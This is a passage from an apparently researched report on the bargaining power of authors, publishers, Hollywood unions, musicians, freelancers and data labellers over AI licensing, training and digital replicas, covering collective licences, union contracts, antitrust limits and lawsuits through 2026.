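Overlapping coverage further weakens each publisher's bargaining position. Suppose that 1,000 local papers together would make a model worth $10 million more to its developer, but they cover so many of the same events that losing any one paper costs the developer only $100. A paper that bargains alone can't get more than $100, so 1,000 separate deals would bring in at most $100,000. A body that could withhold all 1,000 papers at once could ask for up to $10 million for the same articles.

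### Collective licences and the RSL standard

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose this kind of joint bargaining in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*. They argue that journalists, researchers and artists need to negotiate as groups with the companies that build AI products. Otherwise, they warn, wealth will concentrate in those companies and people will have less reason to produce the information that AI depends on. They want trusted intermediaries to represent these groups, and technical tools to manage pooled data and estimate its contribution to a model. It is a position paper and does not test whether developers would pay such intermediaries.

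Music's collecting societies already sell collective licences, each covering many owners' works. This saves a great deal of negotiation. If 10,000 publishers each wanted a contract with ten developers, they would need 100,000 contracts. If each publisher and developer instead signed once with a common body, they would need only 10,010. Anthropic argued in its defence before Judge Alsup that it could never have negotiated individual deals for all the books it wanted, which is also an argument for a collective licence.

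The Really Simple Licensing standard, or RSL, is an attempt to build such a system for the web. Its founders launched it in September 2025 with support from Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and other companies. Websites already use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages to avoid. RSL lets a publisher add licence terms that those programs can read, such as a fee each time a developer copies a page or a model uses it in an answer. A nonprofit, the RSL Collective, offers to negotiate and collect royalties for publishers, who can join for free.

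A robots.txt file can't stop a program that ignores it, and no major AI developer had agreed to honour RSL when it launched. The standard becomes more effective if the companies that deliver web pages to readers block unlicensed developers. Fastly, one of those companies, said it would support this. In the inequality, blocking raises S, the value of what a group can withhold, but a price list alone does not.

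A developer that pays a voluntary collective can still face claims from everyone who didn't join, so b stays low. Nordic countries have a partial remedy called extended collective licensing, under which a sufficiently representative society may also license the works of non-members unless they opt out. A certified class binds people in much the same way. Both methods give a scattered group a representative without asking each member first, and can bind people who never hear about the licence or the lawsuit.

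Administration also costs money, which matters most when each work earns little. The court set aside $18.2 million for running the Anthropic settlement, or about $41 per claimed work. That is a small deduction from a $3,127 payment, but it would exceed a $20 royalty. A web page is likely to earn far less than a book, so a collective for websites will have to automate nearly everything or pay only its larger members.

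Market concentration is a harder objection because it applies to both sides. Competing businesses that fix a joint price can break American antitrust law. ASCAP, a large music collecting society, has operated since 1941 under a court-supervised agreement that, among other things, lets its members license their songs directly. The RSL Collective is also non-exclusive. Non-exclusivity protects members and reduces the legal risk, but it weakens a collective's threat to withhold works, because a developer can make private deals with the most valuable members and ignore the rest.

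OpenAI or Google can pay a large licence fee more easily than a startup can, so collective bargaining could entrench the companies it is meant to restrain. Vincent, Prewitt and Li expect the opposite, because they think it would move money and power towards producers. Both could happen at once, with producers gaining while small developers disappear. A fee that rises with a developer's revenue would help small developers more than a flat one.

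### How fair use changes everyone's leverage

All these prices depend on what a developer may legally take for free. Under Alsup's ruling, a company that buys one copy of a book may scan it and train on it. A developer would therefore pay little more for permission than the price of a used copy plus the cost of scanning it. Organizing wouldn't help authors much, because they can't stop shops from selling second-hand books. News publishers would keep more leverage, since a developer can't buy tomorrow's articles in advance and a publisher can put them behind a paywall.

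But the ruling is risky for a business to rely on. The case settled before an appeals court could review the ruling, and the Authors Guild points out that it applies only to the three named authors, because Alsup certified the class for piracy and not for training. Two days after his decision, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta against thirteen authors. He treated Meta's downloads from pirate libraries as part of its training, which he found to be fair use on the evidence those authors had presented. He also wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, and that his decision affected only the thirteen, because they weren't suing on behalf of a class.

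The Third Circuit's September 2026 ruling for Thomson Reuters gives copyright owners more leverage, though some gain more than others. It binds federal courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the U.S. Virgin Islands, but most of the large AI cases are in California and New York. ROSS competed directly with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw, so if the ruling extends to generative AI at all, it will probably help news publishers whose readers now ask chatbots for the news more than it helps novelists.

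For now, neither side can be sure of winning, which gives both a reason to make deals. Wolters Kluwer expects some companies to buy licences they don't strictly need to avoid a lawsuit. Those licences may help other copyright owners in court, as Reservoir hopes Suno's deals will help it.

If appeals courts eventually reject fair use for generative AI, authors and small publishers could bring class actions over training that are as strong as the piracy claim against Anthropic. But unless Congress or the courts change the registration rules, most of the books that dropped off Anthropic's list would drop off the next one too.

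## Unions, and the freelancers and data workers outside them

A union outlasts any single dispute, unlike the class of authors who settled with Anthropic, and its members can strike as well as sue. But AI developers employ few of the writers and actors whose work their models imitate, so union contracts usually affect developers indirectly, by restricting what the developers' customers may do with their products. For example, a studio that needs an actor's consent to copy their voice has less use for voice-copying software.

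In Hollywood, the Writers Guild of America (WGA) and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA bargain with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which represents studios and streaming services. Some of these companies, such as Amazon, also develop AI models, but they take part in the talks as employers.

### AI clauses in union contracts

About 11,500 film and television writers went on strike on 2 May 2023. In a status sheet from the day before, the WGA (2023) listed three demands about AI: that it not write or rewrite scripts, that it not serve as source material, and that nobody train it on scripts written under the contract. The studios rejected all three and offered annual meetings about new technology. After 148 days on strike, the writers had won the first two.

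These clauses regulate pay and credit rather than banning AI scripts. A company may give a writer text produced by a chatbot if it discloses this, according to WGA East's *Summary of the 2023 WGA MBA*. But the text doesn't count as a script or as source material, so the company must treat the writer as the first writer and can't pay only a rewrite fee, as WGA's *Know Your Rights* explains. If, for example, a first draft pays $100,000 and a rewrite pays $40,000, the clause prevents a studio from saving $60,000 by generating a bad first draft and hiring a writer to rewrite it.

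SAG-AFTRA, which had about 160,000 members, struck for 118 days that same year. Its contract regulates digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a real performer's voice or likeness. SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI* explains that a producer must normally give 48 hours' notice before scanning an actor, describe the intended use and get separately signed consent. The producer needs new consent for a new project or a different use, and usually has to pay. An actor who refuses can still lose the job, because the producer may make scanning a condition of hiring.

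Video game performers went on strike for similar protection in July 2024. Their contract covered about 2,500 people, and the strike lasted more than ten months. The agreement they ratified in July 2025 requires consent and disclosure for replicas and sets minimum rates for using them. The minimum is 7.5 times the usual rate if a game uses a replica to generate new speech during play. Performers can also suspend their consent to new material during a strike.

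Hollywood's writers' and actors' unions did not strike in 2026. The writers reached a deal after about three weeks of talks, according to Fortune (2026). In June, more than 90 percent of the actors who voted approved theirs, on a turnout of about 19 percent, as Dalton (2026) reports in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*.

| Agreement | Strike | Main limits on AI | Main payments |
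|---|---|---|---|
| Writers, 2023 | 148 days | AI text doesn't count as a script, and companies can't require writers to use AI | First-writer pay for work based on an AI draft |
| Actors, 2023 | 118 days | Consent for scans and for most uses of replicas | Payment for most uses of replicas |
| Video game performers, 2025 | More than ten months | Consent for replicas, which performers can suspend during a strike | Minimum rates for replicas |
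| Writers, 2026 | None | Notice of some licences to train AI on scripts | None guaranteed |
| Actors, 2026 | None | Consent for dubbing by replica, limits on replicas during strikes and on synthetic actors | Minimum pay and residuals for replicas made outside the production |

The earlier contract let producers use a replica to translate a performance without asking. The 2026 rules on dubbing close that gap for productions that start filming on or after 1 July 2027, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

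The actors had more trouble with synthetic performers, AI-generated characters that look human but aren't copies of a specific person. The best known is Tilly Norwood. Before the 2026 talks, observers expected SAG-AFTRA to ask for a "Tilly Tax", a payment equal to what a human would have earned in the role. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the studios wouldn't consider it, because their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

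Producers said they don't intend to give a human role to a synthetic performer unless it brings "significant additional value". They must notify the union and bargain, and the union can take them to arbitration if they break the rules. The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", but producers must show that the synthetic performer adds something even a replica of a real actor could not. Producers have to pay for a replica but not for a synthetic performer, so this requirement removes one cheap way around the consent rules.

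It's hard to say whether the clause deters producers as much as the tax would have. An arbitrator may award more than a human actor would have earned. If the award were twice the actor's pay, a producer with less than a 50% chance of losing would expect to pay less than the tax. But Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, estimates that the process would take about a month, and a delay that long can be expensive for a production that has already booked a crew and a studio.

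The 2023 contracts are good evidence that organized workers can win terms without much help from the law. Studios usually own the copyright in scripts and performances made for them, and SAG-AFTRA acknowledges that they own the replicas too. The studios offered the writers only meetings until the writers went on strike. However, the concessions came from employers who needed people to return to work, and few groups have that kind of leverage over a developer.

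### The studios kept control of training

Neither union obtained a ban on training in 2023. The writers reserved the right to argue that their contract or the law already forbids it. SAG-AFTRA says it kept the same right, although its contract doesn't mention that right. The union told members that the courts were still deciding the issue and it couldn't control companies it didn't bargain with.

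Federal labour law was another obstacle. It requires employers to bargain over wages, hours and working conditions, but lets them refuse to discuss most other subjects. SAG-AFTRA says the line between the two isn't clear for AI. Scanning an actor on set is plainly a working condition, but selling a finished film to a developer ten years later is harder to classify.

In 2026 the writers asked for money instead. According to The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI*, WGA negotiator John August argued that a studio licensing scripts to an AI company is reusing writers' work, and that writers have always received a share when their work is reused. The agreement published by the WGA (2026) gives them less. A studio that licenses scripts for training must notify the guild in writing and, if asked, meet to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any".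 The actors' contract has nearly the same clause for performances.

The duty to notify covers only paid licences to a "non-affiliated third party" for training a commercial system open to the public. As worded, it would not apply if Amazon's studio gave scripts to Amazon's own AI developers, or if a studio trained a model for internal use, though the guild can ask about a studio's own use of AI at twice-yearly meetings.

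Writers may have wanted other things more. In its summary of the 2026 deal, the guild described the health fund as a key focus of the talks, and the companies agreed to put $280 million of new money into it over four years. A union has limited leverage, and rising medical bills were a more immediate problem than licences that studios might sell later.

But the writers had less to withhold. A strike stops new scripts, but the studios can still license decades of old ones from their archives. The guild also depends on the studios to enforce the copyrights. Henerson (2026) reports that the guild has urged the studios to "come off the sidelines" in the fight with AI companies.

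### Direct deals between unions and developers

Microsoft is unusual in both developing AI and employing unionized workers whom AI could affect. It owns the video game company ZeniMax, where about 300 quality-assurance testers belong to the Communications Workers of America (CWA). In December 2023 they won a clause that requires ZeniMax to notify the union if AI may affect their work, and to bargain over it on request. Microsoft also committed to using AI to support workers' abilities without harming them. The notice rule is a clear concession because the union can check whether it was notified, while the broader promise is much harder to enforce.

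That same month, Microsoft announced a partnership with the AFL-CIO, a federation of 60 unions that then represented 12.5 million workers. The company promised to share information about AI trends, seek workers' views while developing products and support policies on technical training. Most of these promises count as consultation on the ladder of responses. Microsoft also agreed to a framework for staying neutral if its workers tried to unionize. That agreement is a rule change, and it is valuable because American employers commonly campaign against unions.

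Microsoft had something to gain from neutrality when it first made such an agreement with the CWA in June 2022, because it was seeking regulators' approval to buy the game publisher Activision Blizzard for $69 billion. The CWA had criticized the purchase, but after the agreement it urged regulators to approve it. The union's leverage therefore came partly from its influence in Washington, which scattered users of Microsoft's products could not have offered.

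The American Federation of Teachers obtained pledges worth $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for the National Academy for AI Instruction, which it announced in July 2025. Microsoft promised $12.5 million over five years, OpenAI $8 million plus $2 million in technical support, and Anthropic $500,000 for the first year. The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers in five years, so the companies are contributing less than $60 per teacher.

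This looks more like goodwill spending than a concession. The union does benefit, because it runs the academy and can teach members about the technology's faults as well as its uses. But the companies gave up no control over their products and made no promises about teachers' jobs. They may also gain customers, because a teacher who has learned to plan lessons with a chatbot is more likely to want a school subscription. Even a developer indifferent to teachers' bargaining power would therefore have had a commercial reason to pay for the academy.

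SAG-AFTRA's agreements with companies that sell synthetic voices are firmer than its joint statement with OpenAI about Sora, which had no penalties. The union's January 2024 deal with Replica Studios set terms, including consent and minimum pay, for copying members' voices for use in video games. It made a similar deal with Narrativ for audio advertisements that August. These companies wanted to sell voices that customers could use without legal trouble, so they needed performers to cooperate, unlike a developer that trains on recordings it already has.

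### Why freelancers can't copy the unions

Most illustrators and translators work for themselves, as do many voice actors. Suppose ten illustrators agree not to license any picture for AI training for less than $500. American antitrust law may treat this like an agreement among ten petrol stations to fix the price of fuel. Courts generally condemn price-fixing between competitors without asking whether the price was fair. Congress exempted labour unions in laws of 1914 and 1932, but courts have mostly reserved the exemption for employees.

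The leading case shows that joint action by independent professionals can be both effective and illegal. In 1983 about 100 private lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor clients for an hourly fee, refused new cases until the city raised the fee, which it did within about two weeks. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that the boycott was illegal price-fixing, even though many people thought the old fee was too low.

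Language workers have had the same problem. In 1997 the Federal Trade Commission found that the International Association of Conference Interpreters and its American members had illegally fixed prices, partly by setting minimum daily rates. A union could have bargained for a similar minimum on behalf of employees.

The law has become slightly more favourable to freelancers. In 2022 a federal appeals court allowed jockeys in Puerto Rico, who were independent contractors, to jointly refuse to race for low pay because they were selling only their labour. In January 2025 the FTC adopted a policy of applying similar reasoning to gig workers, though the policy doesn't bind the courts. Both are more useful to a voice actor negotiating over a recording session than to an illustrator licensing finished pictures, which look more like a product than labour.

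Freelancers can still organize under antitrust rules by lobbying, suing as a group or joining a non-exclusive licensing body like the RSL Collective. But the rules make it risky for them to agree on a price and refuse to work for less, which is how a union gets most of its power.

The European Commission went further in September 2022, saying in guidelines that competition law doesn't apply to collective agreements on working conditions for several kinds of solo self-employed people. These include people who earn at least half their work income from one client, work side by side with employees, or find work through a digital labour platform. The Commission also said it would not act against some others who bargain with much stronger companies, such as a client with annual turnover above €2 million or at least ten staff.

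The guidelines would let many European translators bargain with a publisher over whether it can feed their drafts to a machine. They would do much less for an illustrator whose pictures a developer copied from the web, because the illustrator has never worked for the developer. The guidelines only remove a legal danger and don't oblige any company to negotiate, so freelancers still need something they can withhold.

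Two voice actors in New York, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, found out how little protection an individual contract can give. Anonymous clients hired them through the freelance website Fiverr in 2019 and 2020, paying Sage $400 and Lehrman $1,200. According to their lawsuit, the clients said the recordings were for test scripts and academic research but worked for Lovo, a company that sells AI voices. The couple discovered this years later, when they heard what sounded like Lehrman's voice on a podcast about AI. They sued Lovo in May 2024 on behalf of a proposed class.

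In July 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of Lehrman and Sage's trademark and copyright claims, since copyright protects a recording of a voice but not the voice itself. He let them pursue claims for breach of contract and under New York laws on consumer protection and the commercial use of a person's voice. So state law gave two people without union representation a case that may succeed. But a producer working under a SAG-AFTRA contract would have had to describe the replica before the recording session, while Lehrman and Sage had to discover it by chance and find a lawyer.

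Britain's Society of Authors surveyed its members in January 2024, and about 800 replied. Among them, 26 percent of illustrators and 36 percent of translators said they had already lost work because of generative AI. People who had lost work were probably more likely to reply, so the true shares may be lower.

### Data workers and the subcontracting chain

Developers pay the people who label their data and rate their models' answers, which should give these workers more leverage than illustrators have. But developers usually hire them through an outside company, which may use another agency or pay workers by the task as independent contractors. Those independent contractors could face the same antitrust problem as illustrators if they bargained together over pay.

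In late 2021 OpenAI signed contracts worth about $200,000 with the outsourcing company Sama for workers in Kenya to label descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech. The labels helped OpenAI build a filter to keep such text out of ChatGPT. *Time* reported in January 2023 that OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, while the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. Sama said the $12.50 also covered its other costs. Sama ended the work in February 2022, months early, and many of the labellers lost their jobs or moved to lower-paid projects.

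Confidentiality agreements make organizing harder. Workers may be unable to tell outsiders what they do, and some don't know which developer will use their labels. Someone working from home and paid by the task may also never meet a colleague.

Organizing is easier for workers who share an office, as Ostrom's work would suggest. On 1 May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT met in Nairobi and voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. Content moderators remove harmful posts from social networks, and their work resembles the labelling that Sama did for OpenAI. The vote let them speak as a group, but it didn't oblige the technology companies to bargain, because the workers had been employed by contractors.

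Many of the Facebook moderators had already lost their jobs. Sama stopped moderating for Facebook's owner, Meta, in early 2023, and more than 180 moderators sued Meta, Sama and the replacement contractor, Majorel. They alleged that Sama had dismissed them for organizing and that Majorel had refused to hire them. A psychiatrist later diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of them. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that the case against Meta could go ahead there, though Meta argued that it had never employed the moderators. By 2025 Majorel was moderating for Meta in Ghana, where workers were preparing new lawsuits over similar injuries.

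In the United States, members of the Alphabet Workers Union who rated Google's search results and AI answers won a raise in January 2023. They had campaigned against pay of about $10 an hour at a subsidiary of the contractor Appen, and it rose to between $14 and $14.50. They had no formal right to bargain with Google, so they won through organizing, with little help from the law. A year later Google gave notice that it would end its contract with Appen, and the union said this affected at least 2,000 workers. There is no good evidence that Google did this because of the campaign, but the decision shows how easily a developer can remove an organized workforce.

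GlobalLogic workers rated answers from Google's Gemini models. Some had advanced degrees and earned $28 to $32 an hour, while colleagues hired through other agencies earned $18 to $22 for much the same work. The raters compared their pay in online chats and began to organize. In September 2025 *WIRED* reported that more than 200 had lost their jobs in at least two rounds of layoffs. Two workers filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board alleging retaliation. Google said that the raters worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, and that those companies were responsible for their working conditions.

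A union can try to prove that the developer is a joint employer, meaning it shares enough control over the workers that it must bargain with them. About 40 contractors who worked on YouTube Music in Texas proved this. They voted 41 to 0 for a union in 2023, and the NLRB ordered both Google and the contracting firm, Cognizant, to negotiate. Google refused and appealed. Cognizant's contract expired before the appeals court ruled, and in January 2025 the court dismissed the case as moot.

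These cases count against the simple hypothesis that developers defer to any group that organizes. The raters and moderators organized, and some had strong complaints, but the developer could end a contract more cheaply than it could negotiate. Film studios found it harder to replace their writers and actors in 2023, and had to deal with the same unions wherever in the country they filmed.

### When AI can do the strikers' work

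That advantage may not last. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people's work. If AI becomes a cheaper substitute for most of this work, companies can carry on during a strike, and unions lose their leverage. This can happen without any AI system rebelling, as long as competition keeps pushing employers to choose the cheaper option.

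Suppose a strike costs a company $20 million a week and the workers can hold out for ten weeks. The union can then threaten a loss of $200 million. If AI lets the company keep up 80 percent of its business during the strike, the weekly loss falls to $4 million and the threatened loss to $40 million. The workers would have to hold out for fifty weeks to threaten a $200 million loss again.

Unions might not lose their leverage steadily. If AI can do everything in a film except the lead role, and audiences insist on a human star, the star can still stop the whole production. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before AI can do every task. Some unions might therefore be strongest not long before they lose most of their power.

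Performers' unions have tried to keep digital replicas from undermining strikes. Under the 2023 contract, a studio could keep using an actor's replica during a strike if the actor had already consented. The video game agreement lets performers suspend that consent, and the 2026 film and television contract forbids producers to use replicas for work the actor could refuse to do. A synthetic performer isn't a replica of anyone, so it falls under a separate, weaker clause. Both Hollywood contracts expire in 2030, when the unions may have to renew these terms with less bargaining power.

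Workers could also turn to the government, since they would still have votes, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They point to oil-rich states, which depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that taxed AI companies instead of wages might also become less responsive, and those companies would have more money for lobbying. AI could also help police predict and suppress protests. The argument links plausible mechanisms but doesn't estimate how fast any of this would happen. It also assumes that AI would replace nearly all human work, a much stronger condition than replacing some illustrators.

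Jedlička (2026) replies in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the scenario treats people as onlookers, including feedback that makes the problem worse but leaving out the resistance that would slow it down. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. The Hollywood strikes are a recent example of resistance. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than weavers were. People may also react to what they expect AI to do, long before it can replace them.

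This is a good objection to any forecast in which nobody fights back, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that today's protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, and also expects people whose jobs depend on AI companies to form an opposing bloc with far more money. Frightened people also still face Olson's free-rider problem. Writers and actors could act quickly because they already had unions to call a strike, which freelance translators don't have.

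Workers have the most bargaining power while employers still need them. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, and the board did so within days. They had no union, but OpenAI could not have replaced them. Google's raters are in a much weaker position. According to documents seen by *WIRED*, GlobalLogic was using their ratings to train a system that could rate answers automatically. If it works well enough, Google will lose little from a strike, even if every rater has joined a union.

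## Who inside an organized group receives the concession

Unions bargain for the people who do the work, but most of the money from AI developers has gone to companies that control other people's work, such as record labels, publishers and websites. Developers sign with whoever can legally give permission, which may not be the person whose guitar part or forum post the model was trained on.

Economists call the difficulty a principal-agent problem. A principal relies on someone else, the agent, to act for them, but the agent has its own interests and the principal can't easily watch it. Suppose a developer offers a label either a $10 million licence fee, a quarter of which the label must pay to its artists, or $8 million in shares, all of which it can keep. The label would keep $7.5 million of the fee, so if it cares only about its own income, it takes the shares, and the artists lose $2.5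 million without learning about the other offer.

The developer has little reason to interfere in how the group divides the concession. A label that owns its recordings can end a copyright dispute over them even if it pays the musicians nothing. The musicians' chances of getting a share depend on what earlier contracts promised them, whether they can see the new deal, whether they can leave and take their work with them, and whether they have another organization that can act against the label.

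### The musicians' union against the labels

Session musicians are organized through the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), which represents about 70,000 musicians in the United States and Canada. On 5 June 2026, the union sued Universal and Warner over their licences to AI companies. Both labels had licensed recordings to Udio, and Warner had also given Suno a licence, but the union did not sue either developer.

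Its case rests on the Sound Recording Labor Agreement, which sets pay and conditions for musicians on major-label recordings. Article 21 covers any "new use" of a recording, meaning a purpose that the agreement doesn't otherwise cover. The label must pay the musicians what they would have earned if they had made the recording for that purpose. If a label licenses an old pop song to a film, for example, it pays the rate in the union's film agreement. The clause covers recordings made as far back as 1954. The label must also tell the union which recording it has licensed, which artists are on it, who the licensee is and how the licensee will use it.

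The American Federation of Musicians' *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026) alleges that the labels broke both duties. The union says that AI training is a new use, that the deals cover thousands of recordings made under the agreement, and that the labels have neither paid the musicians nor identified the recordings. Many of the claims about the deals begin "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they can't yet prove. The union had to infer much of what the labels agreed to from press releases and news reports.

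Universal replies that Article 21 sets no price for AI. The clause borrows its rates from other union agreements, none of which covers training a model. The union's lawyer conceded this at a hearing on 21 July, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG asks court to dismiss US musicians’ union lawsuit*. Two weeks later, Universal asked the court to dismiss the case.

Universal's lawyer agreed with Judge Edgardo Ramos that the company must work out with the union how much the musicians will benefit. Warner also wants to settle the matter in contract talks, and accused the union of trying to put a "judicial thumb on the negotiation scales", as Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music asks court to dismiss US musicians’ lawsuit* reports. Ramos asked the labels why they shouldn't pay the music's authors, but he also compared the dispute to the one over rap sampling, which the industry eventually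 settled by negotiation.

The union answered on 4 September that the agreement does contain some usable rates. Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files opposition to Universal and Warner motions to dismiss* reports that one applies when a label encodes part of a recording into a computer for playback in another song. That rate seems hard to apply to training, because a trained model doesn't normally play back stored clips. It better fits Udio's planned app, reportedly called Starstruck, which will let fans remix particular recordings.

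The claim to notice looks stronger than the claim to payment, because a label doesn't need a payment rate to tell the union which recordings it licensed. The union argues that the labels' reading would let a company escape the duty to give notice by not giving it.

The two sides were due to finish their written arguments on 11 September, and no ruling had been reported by early December. Ramos has paused discovery, so the union can't yet use the lawsuit to see the licences.

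Meanwhile, the union and the labels are negotiating a new agreement. The old one expired on 31 January 2026, and an extension kept its rates in effect until 31 July, according to the Toronto Musicians' Association's *Sound Recording Labor Agreement*. The American Federation of Musicians' *Human Made Human Paid* (2026), a campaign site the union launched in October, listed the next talks for 3 November. The union wants musicians to be able to refuse AI training and to receive credit and payment for it, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *‘Human Made, Human Paid’* (2026). Winning the lawsuit wouldn't give musicians the right to refuse, because the part of Article 21 that the union relies on provides for payment and notice but not a veto.

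The musicians may well get a rate eventually. Warner's lawyer told Ramos that the agreement's terms on video games and foreign licences came from earlier disputes, which the two sides resolved through bargaining. But a new rate might apply only to future licences and leave the 2025 settlement money with the labels.

Singers had an advantage because their union had already bargained over AI. SAG-AFTRA's 2024 contract with the labels requires clear consent and minimum pay before a label releases a recording with a digital copy of an artist's voice. The instrumentalists are relying on a clause whose earliest versions date from the 1940s.

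### Permission for voices, less often for training

Featured artists and songwriters usually negotiate their own contracts, with help from managers and lawyers. On 22 June 2026, 31 groups representing artists, songwriters and managers published an open letter to the world's labels and publishers, which Music Business Worldwide printed in full. The groups said major companies were notifying artists that they would be opted in to AI uses by default, and were making AI clauses a standard condition of new contracts. The groups wanted artists to be able to refuse without penalty, and to know what percentage of the revenue the creator, the label and the AI company would each receive.

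The IFPI, which represents the recorded music industry worldwide, replied that its members had sued infringers and developed licences to ensure that artists and songwriters "are compensated". It criticised technology companies that take music without permission. *As majors sign more and more AI deals, creator organisations come together* (Complete Music Update, 2026) points out that artists and labels already agree about those companies. The IFPI didn't answer the letter's two questions, which were whether labels can license music without asking the artists and how they share the money.

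Common wording in American record deals could let labels license music for AI training without each artist's approval, according to an April 2026 *Billboard* report relayed by AXS TV. According to the letter, artists still hold many of the rights involved, including rights in their image and personality. Those rights are separate from the copyright in a recording.

The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026), a post on an artists' rights blog, argues that a copyright licence can't authorize an AI company to imitate a performer. This is a good argument against cloning a singer's voice without permission, but a much weaker one for protecting a drummer whose playing helped train a model, unless listeners can recognize that drummer in the model's output.

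The announced deals make a similar distinction between imitation and training, though they don't all draw the line in the same place. The comparison below is based on the companies' announcements and reports by The Decoder, Complete Music Update (*Suno picks up Songkick as part of AI licensing deal*) and Music Week (*Suno rolls out new generation of AI music models*).

| Deal | When the developer needs the artist's permission | What artists will be paid for |
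|---|---|---|
| Universal and Udio, October 2025 | Before any use of the artist's music | Training, and new works that subscribers make from their songs |
| Warner and Suno, November 2025 | To use a name, likeness or voice, or to remix a composition, but not for training | Not specified |
| Believe and Suno, September 2026 | Only "participating" artists and labels are included | Taking part, at an undisclosed rate |
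| Universal and ElevenLabs, September 2026 | Fans can remix "participating artists", with no details of how artists agree | Not specified, beyond a promise of fair compensation |

Universal's deal with Udio appears to give artists more control than Warner's deal with Suno, but the promised opt-in isn't in Universal's own announcement. Believe's deal covers participating labels as well as artists, so a small label might make the choice for its singers. An opt-in for the featured artist also gives the session musicians on the track no choice.

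The day after the Udio deal, the Music Artists Coalition, founded by the manager Irving Azoff, asked about several such gaps. The coalition asked what would happen if two songwriters disagreed about AI training, and whether artists would receive settlement money in cash or only as a reduction in their debts to the label, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG’s Udio deal prompts questions from Irving Azoff*.

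The second question matters because labels commonly pay artists an advance and then keep their royalties until they have recovered it. If A is an artist's share of the AI income and U is the part of the advance still outstanding, the artist receives

A − U, or nothing if U is larger than A.

An artist with a $2,000 share and $50,000 outstanding would get no cash and still have $48,000 to pay off, though the label could truthfully say it had credited the artist.

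Outsiders can't check how much of Suno's money reaches artists. Suno's Jack Brody said the company shares revenue with rights holders but declined to give the terms, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* notes that Suno hasn't disclosed which catalogues it used or how much music they contributed. Without these details, an artist who suspects an underpayment would struggle to estimate it.

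Two Danish musicians' unions want collective agreements with the labels to deal with this imbalance. The headline of Sanganee (2026), in *Musikerforbund mod Al-udbytning*, quotes the view that no individual can frighten a multinational record company. The 31 groups behind the open letter can embarrass a label, but they are similarly weak because, unlike the AFM, they have no collective agreement with the labels to enforce.

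### How authors got half

Judge Alsup included both authors and publishers in the class that settled with Anthropic, so publishers couldn't collect the money first and decide later how much to pass on. American copyright law lets the "beneficial owner" of a right sue as well as the legal owner, and an author who transferred a right to a publisher in return for royalties is a beneficial owner. Session musicians who record as a label's employees have no comparable stake, because the law treats the label as the author of their recording.

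For trade and university press books, the author and publisher split the payment equally by default, so each gets about $1,560 of a $3,127 payment. Either can report that their contract requires a different division. Educational books have no default because their contracts vary more, and a special master, a neutral expert who assists the court, handles disputes.

A judge also has to approve a class settlement, so authors had someone overseeing their representatives. At a hearing in September 2025, Alsup worried that the Authors Guild and the Association of American Publishers might be working behind the scenes to pressure authors into accepting the deal. He withheld preliminary approval until he had seen the claim form and a plan for notifying everyone with a stake in each book. The record labels did not need a judge's approval to settle their suits against Suno and Udio.

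Who gets the money from a voluntary book licence depends heavily on earlier contracts between authors and publishers. In November 2024, HarperCollins confirmed that it was licensing some nonfiction books to an AI company, reportedly Microsoft, and that authors could decline. One author made public an offer that would pay the author and the publisher $2,500 each for a three-year licence. The Authors Guild said that HarperCollins was right to ask permission, because ordinary trade contracts don't give publishers the right to license books for AI training. It also said that half was too much for the publisher to keep.

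Academic authors sign over their entire copyright more often than trade authors do. When the owner of Taylor & Francis, a large academic publisher, announced a deal with Microsoft in 2024 that started with a payment of about $10 million, some of the publisher's authors complained that nobody had asked them. Trade authors have literary agents and the Authors Guild, so organization may explain part of the difference in how the two groups were treated, but HarperCollins also needed permission that Taylor & Francis generally already had.

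### Websites that license their users' posts

Reddit's users have even less claim on what the company earns from their posts. They keep the copyright, but the user agreement gives Reddit a free and permanent licence that it can pass on to other companies. In February 2024, Reddit disclosed data licences worth $203 million over two to three years. Reuters reported that Google alone was paying about $60 million a year. Reddit had about 73 million daily users, so Google's payment came to roughly 82 cents per daily user per year, which is too little for most people to read a contract over, let alone challenge one.

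Users also have little leverage as a group. In June 2023, moderators closed thousands of Reddit's communities to protest new charges for outside software that reads the site. Reddit had introduced them partly because AI developers were using its data for free. Reddit kept the charges and warned moderators that it could replace anyone who refused to reopen a community. The moderators were coordinated enough to disrupt the site, but they couldn't take the old posts with them.

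A licence can still help users without paying them. When Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 for allegedly copying the site without permission, it said its agreements with other developers protect users who delete their posts. Reddit has an interest in making paid access look better for privacy, but a developer that copies the site without an agreement has not promised to protect those users.

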